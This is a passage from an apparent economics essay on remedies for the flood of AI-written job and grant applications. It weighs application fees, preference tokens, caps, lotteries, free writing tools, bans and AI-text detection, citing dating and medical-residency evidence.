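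Women who completed the recordings did better with an AI evaluator than with human ones. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on the human evaluators' shortlists, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later. An employer that uses both the recordings and the AI scores could therefore lose some women at the recording stage but shortlist more of those who remain.

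In a Greenhouse survey that Walker reports, 38% of applicants said they had stopped pursuing a job because of an AI interview. One possible solution is to let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer. In an experiment in the Philippines, 78% of those given the choice picked the AI, but they had lower test scores on average, so an employer can count that choice against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same experiment. In the model, if employers use the choice as evidence, able applicants gain, and weaker ones end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

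### Application fees

A fee makes people think before they apply. Freelancer.com's $8.95 plan already works out to a fee of about 9 cents a bid, but that is too little to stop most people.

Suppose applicants for a job paying $108 are equally likely to win it, and each applies if the expected pay is more than the fee. If we ignore the effort of doing the job, 108 people would apply at a fee of $1. A fee of about $3.70 would reduce the number to 29, the average before ChatGPT. But those 29 people would together pay $108 in fees, as much as the job is worth. Applicants as a group gain nothing unless somebody refunds the fees, for instance to everyone whose application the client reads.

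Willingness to pay a fee also depends on wealth. A newcomer with no income and a 5% chance of being chosen may not pay $3.70, while a financially comfortable rival with a 4% chance pays without hesitation.

### Limited preference tokens

Tokens avoid this problem by giving everybody the same small number of free signals. An applicant attaches one to an application to show special interest, and can't use it elsewhere. A chatbot can write many enthusiastic letters, but it can't create more tokens as long as a central organisation issues them and checks applicants' identities.

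The clearest test comes from online dating. Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, ran two events with 613 participants on a South Korean site. Each person could ask up to ten others for a date and attach a virtual rose to some requests. The site gave a random 20% of people eight roses and the rest two. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%. When the sender was more sought-after than the recipient, a rose raised the chance by more than half, probably because the recipient would otherwise have doubted the sender was serious. Roses did not raise acceptance among the most sought-after recipients.

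Tokens may therefore help a strong applicant convince a modest employer that they would accept an offer. They are weak evidence of ability, which a tailored letter also used to show.

Applicants for urology residencies in the United States use signals on a larger scale. They got 5 each in a 2021–22 pilot, and the number later rose to 30. In the 2022 round, applicants got interviews at 51% of the programmes they signalled and 10% of the others, according to *Program Signaling and Geographic Preferences in the United States Residency Match*. This gap exaggerates the effect of a signal, because applicants tend to signal programmes where they have a good chance.

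The number of applications is more informative. Nwogu and colleagues report survey averages for each applicant:

| Year | Applications | Interview offers | Offers per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 67.5 | 14.2 | 21 |
| 2025 | 51.8 | 14.1 | 27 |
| 2026 | 44.1 | 14.0 | 32 |

Applicants sent a third fewer applications and got about as many interviews. There was no comparison group to show whether signals caused this, but 78% of respondents in 2026 said that having more signals let them apply to fewer programmes. In 2025, 81% of programme directors surveyed used signals as a first screen. When applicants have 30 signals, an application sent without one may have little chance, so the system has begun to work like a cap on applications.

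Theory helps explain how many tokens to issue. Dani, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets*, consider a large market with equal numbers of applicants and employers, in which tastes are random. Each applicant sends *k* identical tokens, and each employer makes one offer, to a random applicant among those who sent it a token. The share of applicants who get an offer is

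1 − (1 − (1 − *e*^(−*k*)) / *k*)^*k*

The share is 63% with one token, 68% with three and 64% with thirty. When each applicant has one token, many employers receive none and make no offer. With thirty, nearly every employer makes an offer, but some applicants get several offers while others get none. If applicants can rank their tokens, the share can rise to about 75%. Dermatology residencies use a simple form of ranking, with 3 gold and 25 silver signals. The percentages don't apply directly to residencies, where programmes interview many people before choosing.

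Tokens are free, but applicants need to know how to use them well. In the dating experiment, 32% of men and 69% of women sent requests without a rose while they still had roses, and about 30% of roses went to the most sought-after people, who ignored them. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* warns that students without mentors, or whose medical school has no dermatology programme, may misjudge where to send signals. But Hatley, Wang and colleagues, in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, found that signals in ear, nose and throat surgery made it less important to have trained for a while at the hospital an applicant hopes to join. A poor student can more easily afford a free token than a month of training in another city.

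### Caps and lotteries

A cap, such as NIH's limit of six applications a year, stops people from applying in bulk and gives them a reason to choose carefully. It is hardest on applicants with a low chance of success per application, because they need more attempts. Someone with a 1% chance per application has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 applications, compared with 64% for someone with a 5% chance. Everyone's odds improve when rivals also send fewer applications, but a newcomer may still need more attempts than the cap allows.

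A funder that uses a lottery stops ranking applicants, at least beyond a certain point. If the European Commission had chosen at random from everyone who scored at least 85% in its 2025 call for postdoctoral fellowships, each would have had a 14% chance of getting one. The applicants with the best proposals would have lost the most, though luck already plays a part in such close decisions.

Applicants would also have had no reason to keep polishing a proposal once it was good enough to enter the draw. But if AI makes it easy to reach the 85% threshold, more people will enter and each will have a smaller chance. A lottery therefore works best when meeting the threshold requires something AI can't easily supply, such as early results. It suits grant proposals of similar merit better than jobs where one bad hire is expensive.

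### Free tools or a ban

An employer could instead keep the letter and give every applicant the same writing tool. In the earlier example, 100 applicants each bought a $20 tool. A free one would save them $2,000 in total, and nobody would lose a place because they couldn't pay.

This closes the access gap, but some people still won't use the tool and others will use it badly. The "two tickets" scheme deals with the first of these problems by running the tool on everybody's résumé.

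Making the tool free doesn't make letters informative again either. In the first worked example, cutting the cost of a letter from $1 to zero doesn't change either group's decision. Giving applicants a free grammar checker would be safer than giving them a free text generator.

A ban on AI help would make letters as informative as they were before AI if everyone obeyed it. If 10 of the 100 applicants secretly break it, each of them has a 14.3% chance of being chosen, while each honest applicant has a 9.5% chance. The employer may also trust letters more because of the ban, which would make cheating even more rewarding.

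Detection helps only if it is good. Suppose the employer rejects everyone its detector flags. If the detector catches a share *d* of those who used AI and wrongly flags a share *f* of those who didn't, cheating pays whenever

1.5 × (1 − *d*) > 1 − *f*

If the detector never flags honest applicants, it has to catch more than a third of cheats to deter them. If it wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants, it has to catch more than 40% of cheats. If it is no better than guessing, as recruiters were in the Dutch letter experiment, the detection rate *d* equals the false-alarm rate *f*, and applicants always gain by cheating. Harsher penalties, such as NIH's power to withhold future awards, can make up for a weak detector, but they also make false accusations more damaging. Non-native speakers would face much of that risk if detectors still flag them more often, and they would also lose a tool that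 helps them write clearly.

A simpler option for employers who no longer trust letters is to stop asking for them. An employer can drop the requirement for all its applicants at once, whereas no applicant can safely be the first to stop writing them.
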